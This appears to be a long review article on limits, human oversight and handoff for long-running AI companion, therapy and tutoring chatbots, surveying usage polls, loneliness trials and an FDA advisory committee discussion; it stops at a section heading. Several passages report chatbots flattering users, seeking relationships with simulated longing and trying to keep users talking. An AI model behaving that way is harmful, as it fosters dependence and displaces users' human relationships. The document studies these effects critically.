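# Bounded long-term care by AI systems: limits, human oversight and return to human relationships

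## Long-running AI support and why limits are proposed

Long-running AI support is help that one AI system gives one person over weeks or longer, with earlier contact shaping later contact. Examples include a therapy program that resumes where the last session stopped, a maths tutor that keeps a record of each pupil's mistakes, and a talking device that asks an elderly man about his hip every morning. Many of these systems are chatbots that run on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. Some are companion chatbots, such as Replika, which are built to sustain a personal or emotional relationship with the user. A general assistant can end up in the same role without anyone planning it.

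Researchers, clinicians and some developers have proposed limits on long-running AI support. The proposals differ a good deal but mostly concern what the system may take on, how much of a person's time it may take up, how much of their history it may retain, who is responsible for it, and how the person returns to relationships with other people.

### What changes when contact continues

The effects of repeated contact with a chatbot build up over time, whereas a single exchange, even one that goes badly wrong, usually leaves little behind. The system stores what the user has told it, so a remark from March can affect an answer in June. The conversations become part of the user's day, before school or after the evening news, and take time from other activities. The user may grow fond of the chatbot. The user may also change too slowly for any single conversation to show it, so a safety test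 that scores answers one at a time will miss the change. For example, someone who rehearses every difficult phone call with a chatbot may find after six months that she no longer makes one without it.

In *The Code That Binds Us*, a paper largely from Google's research laboratories, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) describe a shift from separate tasks to an ongoing relationship between user and assistant. They point out that intimacy and trust between people usually follow repeated interaction over time, which an assistant with a memory of past sessions also provides. Human-like cues such as a voice or the word "I" add to the effect, even for users who know they are dealing with a machine. A user who feels that advice comes from a trusted friend may therefore follow it even when it is wrong.

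*The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey report from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, gives some idea of how attached users become. It covers 1,000 US adults who use chatbots for social or emotional purposes. If they could no longer talk to AI about personal matters, 24% said they would miss it a lot, 40% a bit and 36% not at all. The report's tables (Rainie and Husser, 2026) show that 48% had been interacting with AI for one to two years and 17% for three or more, though these figures would include people who had switched chatbots.

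The share of people who appear attached to AI depends heavily on how the question is worded. When respondents could choose between a tool, mostly a tool, and "somewhat like a friend or confidante", 17% chose the last. When asked directly whether they considered AI a friend, 31% said yes. Among the heaviest users, 29% chose "friend or confidante", compared with 10% of moderate users. This difference could arise because use increases attachment, or equally because attached people use AI more.

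Attachment need not be harmful. Manzini and colleagues put it on a spectrum that starts with a child's fondness for a toy. Designers have more reason to worry about dependence and displacement. Dependence is reliance on the system that the user finds hard to reduce or that weakens their ability to manage without it. Displacement is the loss of contact with other people because the system now does what those people did or takes up time the user spent with them. Only studies lasting weeks or months can establish how often either occurs.

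### Who uses such systems, and how many

People use AI for health in ways that range from structured courses for depression to single questions about a symptom. A quarter of US adults use it for physical or mental health information, according to a Gallup survey of more than 5,500 people in HealthDay's *One in four use AI for health information* (2026). The Washington Times (2026) reported a study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, in which 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had sought advice from a chatbot when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year earlier. The researchers estimated that this was about 8.2 million people, most of whom had told nobody. UA.News' *34% of young US adults used AI chatbots for mental health support* reports another survey, of people aged 18 to 24, in which 34% had used chatbots for this purpose at some time and 27% had done so in the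 past month.

Teenagers use chatbots more for learning than for emotional support, but the two uses overlap. Silberling (2026), in *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support*, reported that 54% of US teenagers use chatbots for schoolwork, 16% for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice.

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults conducted in February. About half use chatbots, and about a quarter do so every day. Ten percent of adults use them for emotional support or advice, and 4% for companionship. In Britain, the government's AI Security Institute surveyed 2,000 adults and found that one in three used AI for emotional support or social interaction, and one in 25 did so daily (AI Productivity, *One in Three UK Adults Now Use AI Chatbots for Emotional Support*).

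Elon's headline figure, 27% of US adult internet users, is much larger than Pew's, mostly because of how Elon defined use. It counted anyone who had used a chatbot in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, including amusement. Only 20% of that group had turned to a chatbot when lonely, or about 5% of adult internet users, which is close to Pew's 4%. In Hindustan Times' *Are we giving up on each other when we befriend AI bots?*, Rainie puts the share of the broader population who call a bot a friend at roughly 8%. These smaller numbers are a better starting point for estimating demand for a companion service, but even they count people who have ever used a chatbot in these ways, which is a looser test than weeks of connected use.

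Use of chatbots for emotional support also varies by age, falling from 20% of adults under 30 to 2% of those aged 65 and over in Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*. Roughly three-quarters of the older group never use a chatbot. An AI companion in an older person's home will therefore often be someone else's idea, which makes consent a harder issue than it is for a student who downloads an app.

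### The four parts of bounded support

Bounded support is long-running support with a stated scope, limits on use, a responsible human and a planned route back to human help. Each part guards against a different failure, so a service with only three of them can still fail.

The scope states whom the service is for and what it may do. Without it, the service can gradually spread to tasks or users for which nobody designed, tested or approved it, a problem known as scope drift. Manzini and colleagues imagine a young person who learns to code with an AI tutor and begins to confide in it, assuming it can handle that too. The assumption may be false, but it is easy to make because a general-purpose model will produce a fluent reply to almost anything.

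Limits on use cover time, stored memory and the system's manner, such as whether it may tell users that it missed them. They are meant to prevent users from becoming dependent on the system or replacing human relationships with it. Manzini and colleagues suggest a range of time limits, from a pop-up notice for an adult after a long session to hard limits that parents can set for a child. As a model for the system's manner, they point to therapists, whose professional norms combine friendliness with emotional distance. Legislators have begun to impose some such limits on companion chatbots.

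Oversight means that a named human, such as a clinician, teacher or relative, has the power and duty to see what the system does, judge it, and change or stop it. An alert is an automatic signal that a conversation or questionnaire answer needs a human's attention. Escalation means passing a case from the system to a human with the authority to act. The user may also choose a trusted contact in advance, whom the service will tell if the user seems to be in danger. Oversight fails when no one notices that a user is getting worse, or when a dashboard records the decline but no one has a duty to read it.

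A route back to people protects users from two risks. They may stay with the system because it doesn't connect them with anyone else, or they may lose it suddenly through provider withdrawal, in which an operator or regulator removes or alters the service regardless of users' needs. In early 2023, the company Luka discontinued some features of its Replika companions, and users described the loss as that of a best friend or partner. Manzini and colleagues give a less emotional example, in which a visually impaired person decides against joining a support programme because an AI assistant already helps her find her way around the city. She then depends on a developer that has made no commitment to her.

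The route from AI support back to human relationships can include a warm handoff, fading and discharge. In a warm handoff, the service introduces the user to the next helper and briefs that helper, so that the user does not have to start again. Fading is the planned reduction of help as the user becomes able to do without it. Discharge is the planned end of a course of support, with criteria for ending it, a follow-up and a way to return to the service.

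Bounded support does not need an end date. A man with chronic lung disease might use a symptom diary and breathing coach for the rest of his life. His support is bounded if the system keeps to those tasks, a nurse reviews the record every quarter, and he can reach the clinic through it. A two-week mood app is unbounded if it answers any question at any hour and no named person is responsible for it. When support is open-ended, regular review takes the place of discharge, and gradually withdrawing the support may be the wrong aim, as it would be with a hearing aid.

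### The case for limits

People who favour limits tend to start with providers' financial incentives. Suppose a subscription costs $15 a month. A user who feels better after three months and cancels has paid $45, while one who stays for two years has paid $360. The second user is worth eight times as much, even if the provider means no harm. Manzini and colleagues argue that commercial incentives also shape design, favouring products that satisfy short-term wants. Developers tune their systems on clicks and ratings because these are easy to measure, although they are only distantly related to what people would want on reflection. An assistant that always agrees with users scores well on these measures but gives them no reason to reconsider.

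In the Elon survey, 35% of users said their bot sometimes agrees with them too much, and 27% said it sometimes wants to keep them talking. Only 6% said it discourages them from talking with other people. These are users' impressions and do not establish what any company intended.

The wider argument in *The Code That Binds Us* rests on four values taken from human relationships. Benefit rules out direct harm through disturbing output or bad advice. Human flourishing requires room to develop, which constant flattery takes away. Respect for autonomy forbids a developer to exploit emotional dependence. Care is the most demanding, because it falls on the company as a third party to the relationship. If people have come to rely on a service for essential needs, its developer should take steps to protect them when it closes. The paper sets a deliberately low standard, meant to exclude inappropriate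 relationships and leave people free to choose among the rest. It also concedes that its values come from Western traditions, and that some users want an AI precisely because it is not a person, so human norms may be the wrong measure.

The financial argument for limits applies only to providers that earn by the month. A clinic that receives a fixed price for each course of treatment instead has an incentive to discharge people early, so its users need a guaranteed minimum amount of care more than a cap.

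### The case against them

Opponents of limits ask what the user would have instead. One respondent to the Elon survey, isolated by poor health, wrote, "I do rely on AI to fulfill my social needs." A cap of 30 minutes a day would not give that person more human contact. Cost also rules out other alternatives for some people. Among people who had recently used AI for health information, 14% told Gallup that they were unable to pay for a doctor's visit, and 27% that they did not want to pay for one.

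Oversight could also make people less willing to disclose suicidal feelings. Another respondent described AI as a place to vent such feelings "without fear of judgment or action". A named human with a duty to act would remove what this person values. This is a serious objection, since 39% of Elon's respondents had told AI things they would not tell other people.

A more general objection is that limits are paternalistic. Adults decide for themselves how to spend their evenings, and a company or clinic that overrules them needs a reason. Manzini and colleagues share some of this concern, warning against assistants that make decisions at odds with a user's own idea of a good life. They draw on shared decision-making in medicine, where doctor and patient choose a treatment together.

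In Verasight's *Most Americans who use AI chatbots for mental health have someone else* (September 2025), 74% of 353 people who had used AI for mental health or emotional support said they would have someone else to talk to, and 17% said they would not. The sample is small, with a margin of error of almost seven points, and people who have someone to talk to in theory may not be able to reach them when they need to. Still, about one user in six is too many for designers to treat as an exception.

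The objection applies most strongly to caps on time. It is a weak argument against stating the scope of the AI's support, and it arguably strengthens the case for helping users return to human relationships, because isolated users have the most to lose when a provider changes its product. The charge of paternalism is weaker when users set their own limits or are children. The remaining dispute is about who sets the cap for a competent adult and when a human may step in without that adult's consent.

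### The language of care

Another objection concerns the people who already do care work. Emmer De Albuquerque Green, Macaskill and Steffeney (2026), from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI and two organisations in the care field, argue in *AI companies are adopting 'care language'* that this language gives companies the moral authority of caregivers. They note that Anthropic wants its model Claude to show genuine care for users, and that OpenAI has recommended care work for displaced workers. They say the language can disguise products that serve the company, which they call care-washing, when discouraging use would often be more caring. They also argue that once people accept that software can care, the absence of a human visitor seems more tolerable, and that carers may lose money if governments treat AI as a solution to needs that require investment in people.

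The last claim is a forecast, and the essay gives no budget figures to support it. The essay also acknowledges that the new vocabulary might make caregiving more visible, and that AI can help carers if products serve them first. *Who gets to define care in the age of AI?*, by Emmer De Albuquerque Green, links the question to England, where the Casey Commission was due to ask the public in summer 2026 what adult social care is for and who should provide it.

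Anyone who commissions a service has to pay for the hours that human oversight takes. If a council cuts its visiting budget to buy an AI home companion, the person formally responsible for oversight may have no time to do it.

### Three invented services

The following three services are invented, and they serve as worked examples for the decisions that a designer or commissioner has to make.

The first is a 12-week service that a regional health provider offers to 1,000 adults with mild or moderate depression. They talk to the system on their phones between contacts with a small team of clinicians. With so many users, even a rare event is likely to happen to someone.

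An AI algebra tutor works with a class of 30 pupils over one school year. Their teacher sees them several times a week and can watch them work without the tutor. The tutor can help a pupil complete every exercise and still leave that pupil unable to solve an equation alone at the end of the year.

The home companion's only user is an 82-year-old woman who lives alone. It chats with her, reminds her to take her tablets and plays the radio. Her daughter, who set up the device, lives in another town and phones on Sundays. The arrangement has no end date, and no clinician is involved unless somebody calls one.

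## What weeks and months of use do to users

Researchers can study the effects of long-term AI support by taking AI away from people who already use it, assigning people to use it, or following users for a year without interfering. Taking it away shows what regular users gain or lose by stopping. Assigning it shows what happens to people who chat because a researcher asked them to, and they may differ from people who sought out a chatbot themselves. Following users records their ordinary habits but doesn't establish whether those habits caused any changes in them.

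Most of the effects in these studies are small. Researchers usually express them in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores vary. If loneliness scores follow a bell curve and a treatment lowers them by 0.1 standard deviations, the average treated person will be less lonely than about 54% of untreated people, compared with 50% if the treatment did nothing. An effect of 0.5 standard deviations would raise that to 69%. A small average effect can still matter for a product with millions of users, and it can conceal large changes in a few people. An effect is "statistically significant" if chance alone would rarely produce it, but it may still be tiny.

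### Taking AI away

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to stop using AI assistants. The team, from Stanford, Oxford and Carnegie Mellon, randomly assigned 625 people to stop for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices. Because the one-day group also gave up AI assistants, it is less likely that the comparison merely reflects enthusiasm for a digital detox.

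Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group. The 14-day group also had more contact with people in person (0.18) and felt more socially supported (0.10). In short daily surveys, the gap in social contact widened over the 14 days. Two weeks after the ban ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16. There was no clear effect on mood, general well-being or working hours.

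Few of these people used ChatGPT as a friend. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84% of them, and only 3.2% of the collected conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. Zhao and colleagues suggest that small requests for help are themselves a form of social contact. For example, someone who gets a recipe from ChatGPT doesn't call their mother for it. Participants' written answers partly support this idea, though perhaps less than one would expect. Of the responses, 7.7% mentioned asking other people for help that would otherwise have come from AI, while 42% described little or no change in their social lives. This is still displacement in the sense defined earlier, and the evidence is causal because the study randomly assigned who stopped using ChatGPT for two weeks.

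The experiment has several weaknesses. It excluded anyone who wanted more than $40 a week to give up AI, which probably removed the most dependent users. By the final survey, 26% of the one-day group had dropped out, compared with 14% of the 14-day group, whose members could earn a much larger bonus. Statistical corrections for the dropouts gave similar estimates. About a fifth of those who finished the 14 days had broken the ban. Participants knew which group they were in, and those who had just gone two weeks without AI may have expected to feel less lonely.

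In a secondary result relevant to time limits, people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer benefited more from stopping, but how many minutes they normally used it each day made no difference. Zhao and colleagues think that AI may become part of people's routines over months or years, so that stopping changes more of their day. However, they didn't assign people to long or short histories with ChatGPT, and early adopters may differ from later ones in other ways.

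### Assigning people to use AI

A single conversation with a companion chatbot seems to relieve loneliness. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uğuralp and colleagues, 2024) reports a week-long experiment in which participants' average loneliness score fell 7.6 points after a chat, from about 37. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026), a review of the field, describes this relief as momentary. The relief recurred through the week but did not build up.

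Longer trials have found little evidence of a lasting benefit. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika or to play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Word games are a good comparison because they also involve typing alone on a device every day. Among the 155 people who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or perceived effects on their relationships. But with fewer than 80 people in each group, the trial was likely to detect an effect only if it was at least about 0.45 standard deviations, more than four times the loneliness effect in the ChatGPT experiment.

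The Replika group reported a stronger wish for company than the word-game group after one week and after two, scoring about 1.95 on a five-point scale against 1.5. The difference had disappeared by day 21. Guingrich and Graziano interpret the higher scores as a greater desire to connect with other people. But they had asked whether participants wanted or needed someone to talk to, support or company "right now", so a higher score could also mean that the chats had left a need unmet.

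Four weeks after the trial, 22% of those in the Replika group who answered a follow-up survey had kept using the chatbot, compared with 62% for the word games. This suggests that companion chatbots are not habit-forming for everyone, but it is less informative about people who seek one out.

#### How the system behaves

A chatbot's manner may matter more than whether someone uses one at all. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) compared five versions of the same language model, ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. The versions were made with a steering vector, a mathematical adjustment to the model's internal activity that researchers can turn up or down. The warmer versions joked, expressed simulated emotion and talked about experiences they could not have had. In the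 main trial, 2,028 British adults talked with one randomly assigned version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The trial also randomised whether they discussed emotional topics or politics, and whether the chatbot could draw on their earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

In the first session, users rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Users did not find the relationship-seeking versions clearly more helpful at any stage.

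Attachment, however, increased. On average over the month, sadness when conversations ended was 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions. This sadness rose over the four weeks, mostly in the last one, when participants were about to lose daily access. Over the same period, participants felt less understood by the chatbot. Kirk and colleagues describe this as wanting something more while liking it less, a pattern that psychologists also associate with dependence. A 6-point difference in sadness falls far short of dependence, and some of the late rise may be ordinary regret at the end of a routine. But the four weeks of conversation brought no discernible benefit to psychosocial health to justify the attachment.

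Attachment peaked with the moderately relationship-seeking versions, not the warmest ones. The researchers estimated that the median model released in 2025 was already on the warm side, at 0.28 on a scale where 0 was the unmodified model and 1 was the warmest version they tested.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies of AI that affirms what its users already think. The studies involved 3,075 people and included a three-week experiment with a sample representative of the US population. Over those three weeks, users became nearly as likely to seek personal advice from the sycophantic AI as from close friends and family, and they reported less satisfaction with their real social interactions. When offered a choice, most people preferred the sycophantic style because it made them feel understood,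 rather than for the quality of its advice.

Flattery could therefore harm relationships even if users spend little time with a chatbot. A friend who tells you that you were rude to your sister seems less appealing than a chatbot that takes your side.

#### The amount of use

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a joint study by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, in which researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Loneliness fell slightly across the whole study, and so did socialising with real people. Every group used ChatGPT, so either change could have come from the season or the holidays rather than from ChatGPT.

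Participants who chatted for longer ended the month lonelier, less sociable and more emotionally dependent on the chatbot, even after adjustment for their starting levels. Participants chose how long to chat, so this doesn't prove that heavy use does harm. A bad month may lead someone both to chat for longer and to end the month lonelier. The range of use was also narrow. The average participant spent 5.3 minutes a day with ChatGPT, and the heaviest user averaged under 28. Guingrich and Graziano, reviewing the study, point out that the associations were also small.

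At the same amount of use, people who spoke with the chatbot were less lonely and less dependent on it than those who typed. This advantage faded among people who used it for longer, and in that group, those who spoke with the neutral voice socialised less than those who typed.

#### A chatbot or another person

For a lonely person, the most important comparison may be between an AI companion and human company. De Freitas describes a trial in which texting every day with a randomly chosen human peer reduced loneliness more than texting every day with an AI companion. He adds that the human pairs had met briefly in person beforehand and that it is unclear whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations, so the comparison may have been uneven.

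In De Freitas's earlier experiments, a chatbot relieved momentary loneliness about as well as a human stranger. The two results are compatible because a stranger has little advantage over a chatbot in a single conversation, but over several weeks may become a friend or, as he suggests, introduce the user to other people.

### Following users for a year

Trials rarely last more than a month, so evidence about longer periods comes mainly from panel studies, which survey the same people repeatedly. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) followed more than 2,000 adults for 12 months. The participants lived in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia and answered four surveys, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*.

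Folk and Dunn's results depended on how they measured loneliness. On a single question about emotional isolation, people became lonelier after their social use of chatbots increased. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection. Both processes may occur, with lonely people turning to chatbots and becoming somewhat lonelier as a result. Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory and urge caution.

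*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform where people chat with invented personas, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who had used chatbots intensively at the start tended to still do so, and they used them more for companionship and confided in them more than other users did. People who were more engaged with chatbots at the second survey spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being.

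In the model, a person one standard deviation above average in intensity of use spends about 0.17 standard deviations less time with other people. Each additional standard deviation of in-person contact is associated with well-being about 0.14 standard deviations higher. Multiplying the two gives a loss in well-being of roughly 0.02 standard deviations through this pathway, too small to notice in an individual user.

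#### Why panels cannot settle the direction of cause

A woman whose marriage ends in March might start talking to a chatbot in April and be lonelier by July than she was in January. In panel data, her chatbot use would rise before her loneliness did, although the divorce caused both. Adjusting for her loneliness in January would not remove the problem, because the divorce happened later. Researchers would have to ask about every event that might matter, or randomly assign who gets the chatbot.

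The Character.AI study treats chatbot use as reducing time with other people, but the researchers measured both at the second survey, so the effect could run the other way. For example, a student who has just moved to a new city might talk to Character.AI because they have few people to see. More than 60% of the original participants had also left by the second survey, and those who stayed may differ from those who left.

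Panel studies can still help identify who might be at risk, even when the cause is uncertain. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes research in which people with limited social networks who sought emotional support from AI companions had lower well-being. A service could reasonably offer such people more human contact without first proving that the chatbot had harmed them.

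### How practical use becomes emotional use

*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) followed up with 114 adults a year after a five-week experiment. During the experiment, people who had used AI for social and emotional purposes became more attached to it but no more dependent on it. The follow-up measured problematic use, meaning use that a person finds hard to control and that interferes with the rest of life. People who had started with stronger motives for using AI reported more of it, whether the motive was company, escape, entertainment or getting things done.

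What people used AI for explained this link better than how often they used it. Even among people with practical motives, the risk was mostly tied to using AI to manage feelings. The questionnaire may exaggerate this connection because the scale behind it counts using AI to relieve helplessness or anxiety as one sign of problematic use. Loneliness at the start did not reliably predict problematic use, and age was the only personal characteristic in the study that did.

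In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied 18 Americans over six months who were already using general-purpose chatbots for emotional support. Eight of them kept a diary for four weeks. Most participants had begun with work, study or planning and gradually moved on to personal matters, a change this report calls scope drift. One of them recalled, "I don't think I actually realized it was happening."

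The participants valued the chatbots for being immediate, cheap and free of judgement. They also described dependence and one-sided validation, but many continued despite these worries because the alternatives were worse. One could not pay $200 for therapy, and others did not want to burden their friends again. For most of them, according to Vecchione and colleagues, the chatbot filled gaps in their existing support and did not replace it. A chatbot conversation at two in the morning, for example, does not replace one with a therapist who is asleep. A study of 18 volunteers can't establish how common any of this is, but it shows why losing a chatbot could be harder for such people than for the paid volunteers who gave up ChatGPT.

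Attachment may also carry over from one AI system to another. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, asked 110 people with AI companions to talk once a week with a generic chatbot. From the third week, they began to see the chatbot more as they saw their own companions. A neutral design may therefore protect people less if they already have a relationship with an AI.

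### Relief of symptoms

A chatbot could help with depression without reducing loneliness, so a clinical service needs evidence about symptoms. Suh and colleagues cite findings that chatbots designed for clinical purposes reduced depression and distress, but describe the long-term effects as uncertain. De Freitas mentions a six-week study in which a wellness-oriented companion app improved college students' emotional and general well-being compared with students who did not get it.

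Vecchione and colleagues are more sceptical, noting that company employees with a financial stake carried out several of the early favourable studies. They also argue that results from a structured treatment program do not extend to a general-purpose chatbot with no clinical validation. This caution is sensible for a commissioner, because the two can look much the same on a phone.

How much a symptom trial can show depends on its comparison group. Suppose users of a depression program improve by 6 points on a symptom scale, the figure an advertisement would probably use, while people on a waiting list improve by 3. The waiting group might have improved through natural recovery, since people often seek help when they feel worst. The program's apparent benefit is then 3 points, some of which could come from attention or the expectation of getting better. If a third group reads self-help material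 for the same amount of time and improves by 5 points, the program's own content adds about 1 point.

Follow-up also matters. A 12-week program that lifts mood while it lasts is worthwhile, but a patient who relapses by week 20 needs another plan. A commissioner should therefore ask whether the trial tested the same product on people with similar symptoms, what the comparison group received, and how participants were doing several months after the program ended.

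### Why the findings conflict

The studies appear to disagree about whether AI makes people lonelier, but much of the disagreement comes from differences in what they compared.

| Study | Comparison | Period | Finding on loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | Before and after each chat | One week | Lower after chatting |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Replika or word games | Three weeks | No significant difference |
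| Fang and colleagues | Kinds of ChatGPT use, with no AI-free group | Four weeks | Slightly lower overall, higher among heavier users |
| Zhao and colleagues | Two weeks or one day without AI | Two weeks, then follow-up | Lower after the longer break |
| Folk and Dunn | Changes in people's own use | One year | Depends on the measure |

The findings conflict partly because the studies covered different periods. De Freitas and colleagues measured effects over an hour, while Guingrich and Graziano measured them over three weeks. A chat can relieve loneliness for an hour even if regular use doesn't reduce it over a month.

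Starting to use a chatbot also differs from stopping. Giving someone Replika for three weeks adds ten minutes to an otherwise unchanged routine. Taking ChatGPT from someone who has relied on it for two years removes a tool they use throughout the day and sends some of their questions back to colleagues and relatives. A small effect of stopping is therefore compatible with no visible effect of starting. The Replika trial was also smaller, so it could more easily have missed a small effect.

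Who the users are probably matters too, though the evidence is inconsistent. Research described by Stanford HAI associates companion use with lower well-being in people with small social networks. Guingrich and Graziano found that their more vulnerable participants reported no greater social effects than the others, but there were only 31 of them. People who join a study for money may also stop using a companion more easily than people who downloaded one because they were lonely.

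Some results conflict because the researchers asked participants different questions. In Kirk's trial, emotional conversations increased reliance by almost 9 points compared with political ones, and the gap grew over the month. In Fang's trial, people assigned to personal topics became slightly less emotionally dependent than those who could discuss anything. Kirk's measure of reliance included acting on the chatbot's advice, which people are more likely to do about a quarrel at home than about UK policy. Fang measured distress at separation from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it. The comparison groups also differed, because the people in Fang's could talk about their feelings if they wished.

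The amount of use might explain other differences, but these trials cannot test that because none of them assigned people to different amounts of use, such as ten minutes or an hour a day.

### What follows for the choice of limits

The experimental evidence is stronger for limiting how a system talks to users than for limiting how many minutes they spend with it. Kirk and colleagues randomly varied how strongly each person's chatbot sought a relationship, and the relationship-seeking versions produced more attachment than the cold ones. Users did not find the relationship-seeking versions more helpful, so a provider could remove simulated longing and invented life stories without making the service less useful, though it might have to accept lower ratings in the first week. Ibrahim's results also support reducing flattery, but they suggest that many users will miss it.

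A daily cap is harder to justify from these studies. The heaviest user in Fang's trial averaged no more than 30 minutes a day, so a 30-minute cap would not have affected that person on an average day. In Kirk's trial, attachment grew even though conversations lasted ten minutes or less. A cap may still protect someone who talks to a chatbot for five hours a night, but the trials that assigned chatbot use included few such people, if any. Designers who set a cap should treat the number as a judgement and be ready to change it.

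How long someone has used a system, and what they use it for, may deserve more attention than their minutes of daily use. The ChatGPT experiment suggests that displacement could increase over years of use, and the study by Suh and colleagues suggests watching for a shift towards using the system to manage feelings. Both findings favour a scheduled review over a timer alone. In the algebra class, a pupil who spends 15 minutes a day on equations needs a different response from one who spends that time describing arguments at home.

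The provider of the 12-week depression service should also measure human contact separately from symptoms. A patient could become less depressed while seeing fewer friends, and a mood questionnaire would record only the improvement. The provider could ask patients at the start and at each review how often they see or speak to other people, which would take a minute or two. The answers wouldn't prove that the program had caused a change, but they would give a clinician a reason to ask the patient about it.

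The evidence is thinnest for the 82-year-old with the home companion. The average participant was 40 in Fang's trial and 34 in Guingrich and Graziano's, and most could presumably arrange to see someone. De Freitas suggests that older people who have lost family or pets may be especially susceptible to a system that appears to need their care, but he does not present this as a finding. Since there is no safe number of minutes to look up, the woman's daughter can keep track of whether her mother still rings her friends and whether they still visit, starting before the device arrives.

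## Deciding whom the service is for and what it may do

A provider has to decide what the service is for before it can choose sensible limits on time, memory or manner. A scope statement records that decision in a page or two. It lists the condition or goal, whom the service admits and turns away, what the system may do, what only a human may do, how long the support lasts, and what happens when a user asks for something else.

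The description of the service should be specific enough that two people reading the same conversation would agree on whether the system had kept to it. "Supports emotional well-being" is too vague because almost any conversation would qualify. "Teaches six exercises for low mood to adults whom a clinician has assessed" is specific enough, and clinicians can also use it to see whom not to refer.

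### The FDA committee's hypothetical device

On 6 November 2025, the Digital Health Advisory Committee discussed how broad an AI therapist's scope should be. The committee is made up of outside experts who advise the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) describes the hypothetical product that the agency asked the committee to consider. A doctor prescribes a chatbot, built on a large language model, to adults aged 22 or over who have major depressive disorder and are not in therapy. The hypothetical patient has become tearful under stress and has always refused therapy, but is willing to try software.

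That description covers the condition, the users and how they get access. It doesn't specify how long the device should be used or mention any human role after the prescription, and much of the committee's advice addressed these omissions. Members thought the device could help people in rural areas or on long waiting lists sooner, but they also worried about missed signs of harm, unsafe advice and overuse.

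The FDA then asked committee members how their views would change if the manufacturer expanded the product. Members considered every expansion riskier than the original, according to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025).

In an over-the-counter version for people who already had a diagnosis, no prescriber would check how ill the buyer was. In the transcript of the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025), Wayne Goodman, a psychiatrist, wanted to limit it to people scoring below 10 on the PHQ-9, a nine-question depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27. He doubted, though, that a self-reported score could guarantee that a person's depression was mild. Other members wanted proof of the diagnosis, and Melissa Clarkson, the consumer representative, pointed out that a relative could use the same phone.

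The next version would itself diagnose depression, in people no clinician had seen. Members thought this much riskier because low mood can have physical causes or come from substance use, and they did not believe current systems could reliably rule these out. A version that diagnosed and treated several conditions related to sadness worried them most, since each added condition makes it easier to miss another. Clarkson feared a divided health system in which affluent people see clinicians and poorer people get bots.

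For patients aged 21 and under, members were more cautious even about the prescribed version. They wanted manufacturers to design it for each age group, run large trials with child specialists and give clinicians continuous oversight. They were very uncomfortable with selling it to young people over the counter or letting it diagnose them.

Each expansion changes one line of the scope statement but weakens others that depend on it. Dropping the requirement for a prescription also removes the medical assessment, the judgement of how severe the condition is, and the person most likely to notice if the patient gets worse. A provider that changes one line should therefore reconsider the whole statement.

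A service's scope can also be too narrow. Nicholas Jacobson of Dartmouth, whose team built the therapy chatbot Therabot, warned the committee against rigid rules that tie a product to one diagnosis or to a prescription, partly because many patients have several conditions. He reported strong improvements in depression, anxiety and eating-disorder symptoms in a randomised trial, although staff monitored all the messages and intervened when necessary. A depression service would be little use to many depressed people if it refused to discuss worry, and it can discuss worry without claiming to treat an anxiety disorder.

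### Assessment, reminders and a plan for worsening symptoms

The committee wanted a clinician to evaluate each patient, including for substance use and metabolic conditions, before prescribing the device. Goodman gave thyroid testing as an example. The patient and clinician should also agree in advance what to do if symptoms get worse. Clarkson imagined using the device herself and said she might not be in a state of mind to act on a hotline number that suddenly appeared.

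Jessica Jackson, a psychologist, proposed automatically reminding users what the device is for and how long to use it, such as eight weeks for a named condition, and reminding clinicians of scheduled check-ins. These reminders would cost little, but Tom Maddox, a cardiologist, argued that reminders alone cannot overcome automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. He thought regulators might have to limit what such systems may do. These are expert opinions about a product that doesn't exist, so a provider should still check whether its own users notice and understand the reminders.

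Members also wanted to prevent scope drift, which they called "scope creep", and to let prescribers see how patients use the device. The chair, Ami Bhatt, asked for further ideas on preventing scope drift in products for young people, but nobody offered any.

### A scope statement for the depression service

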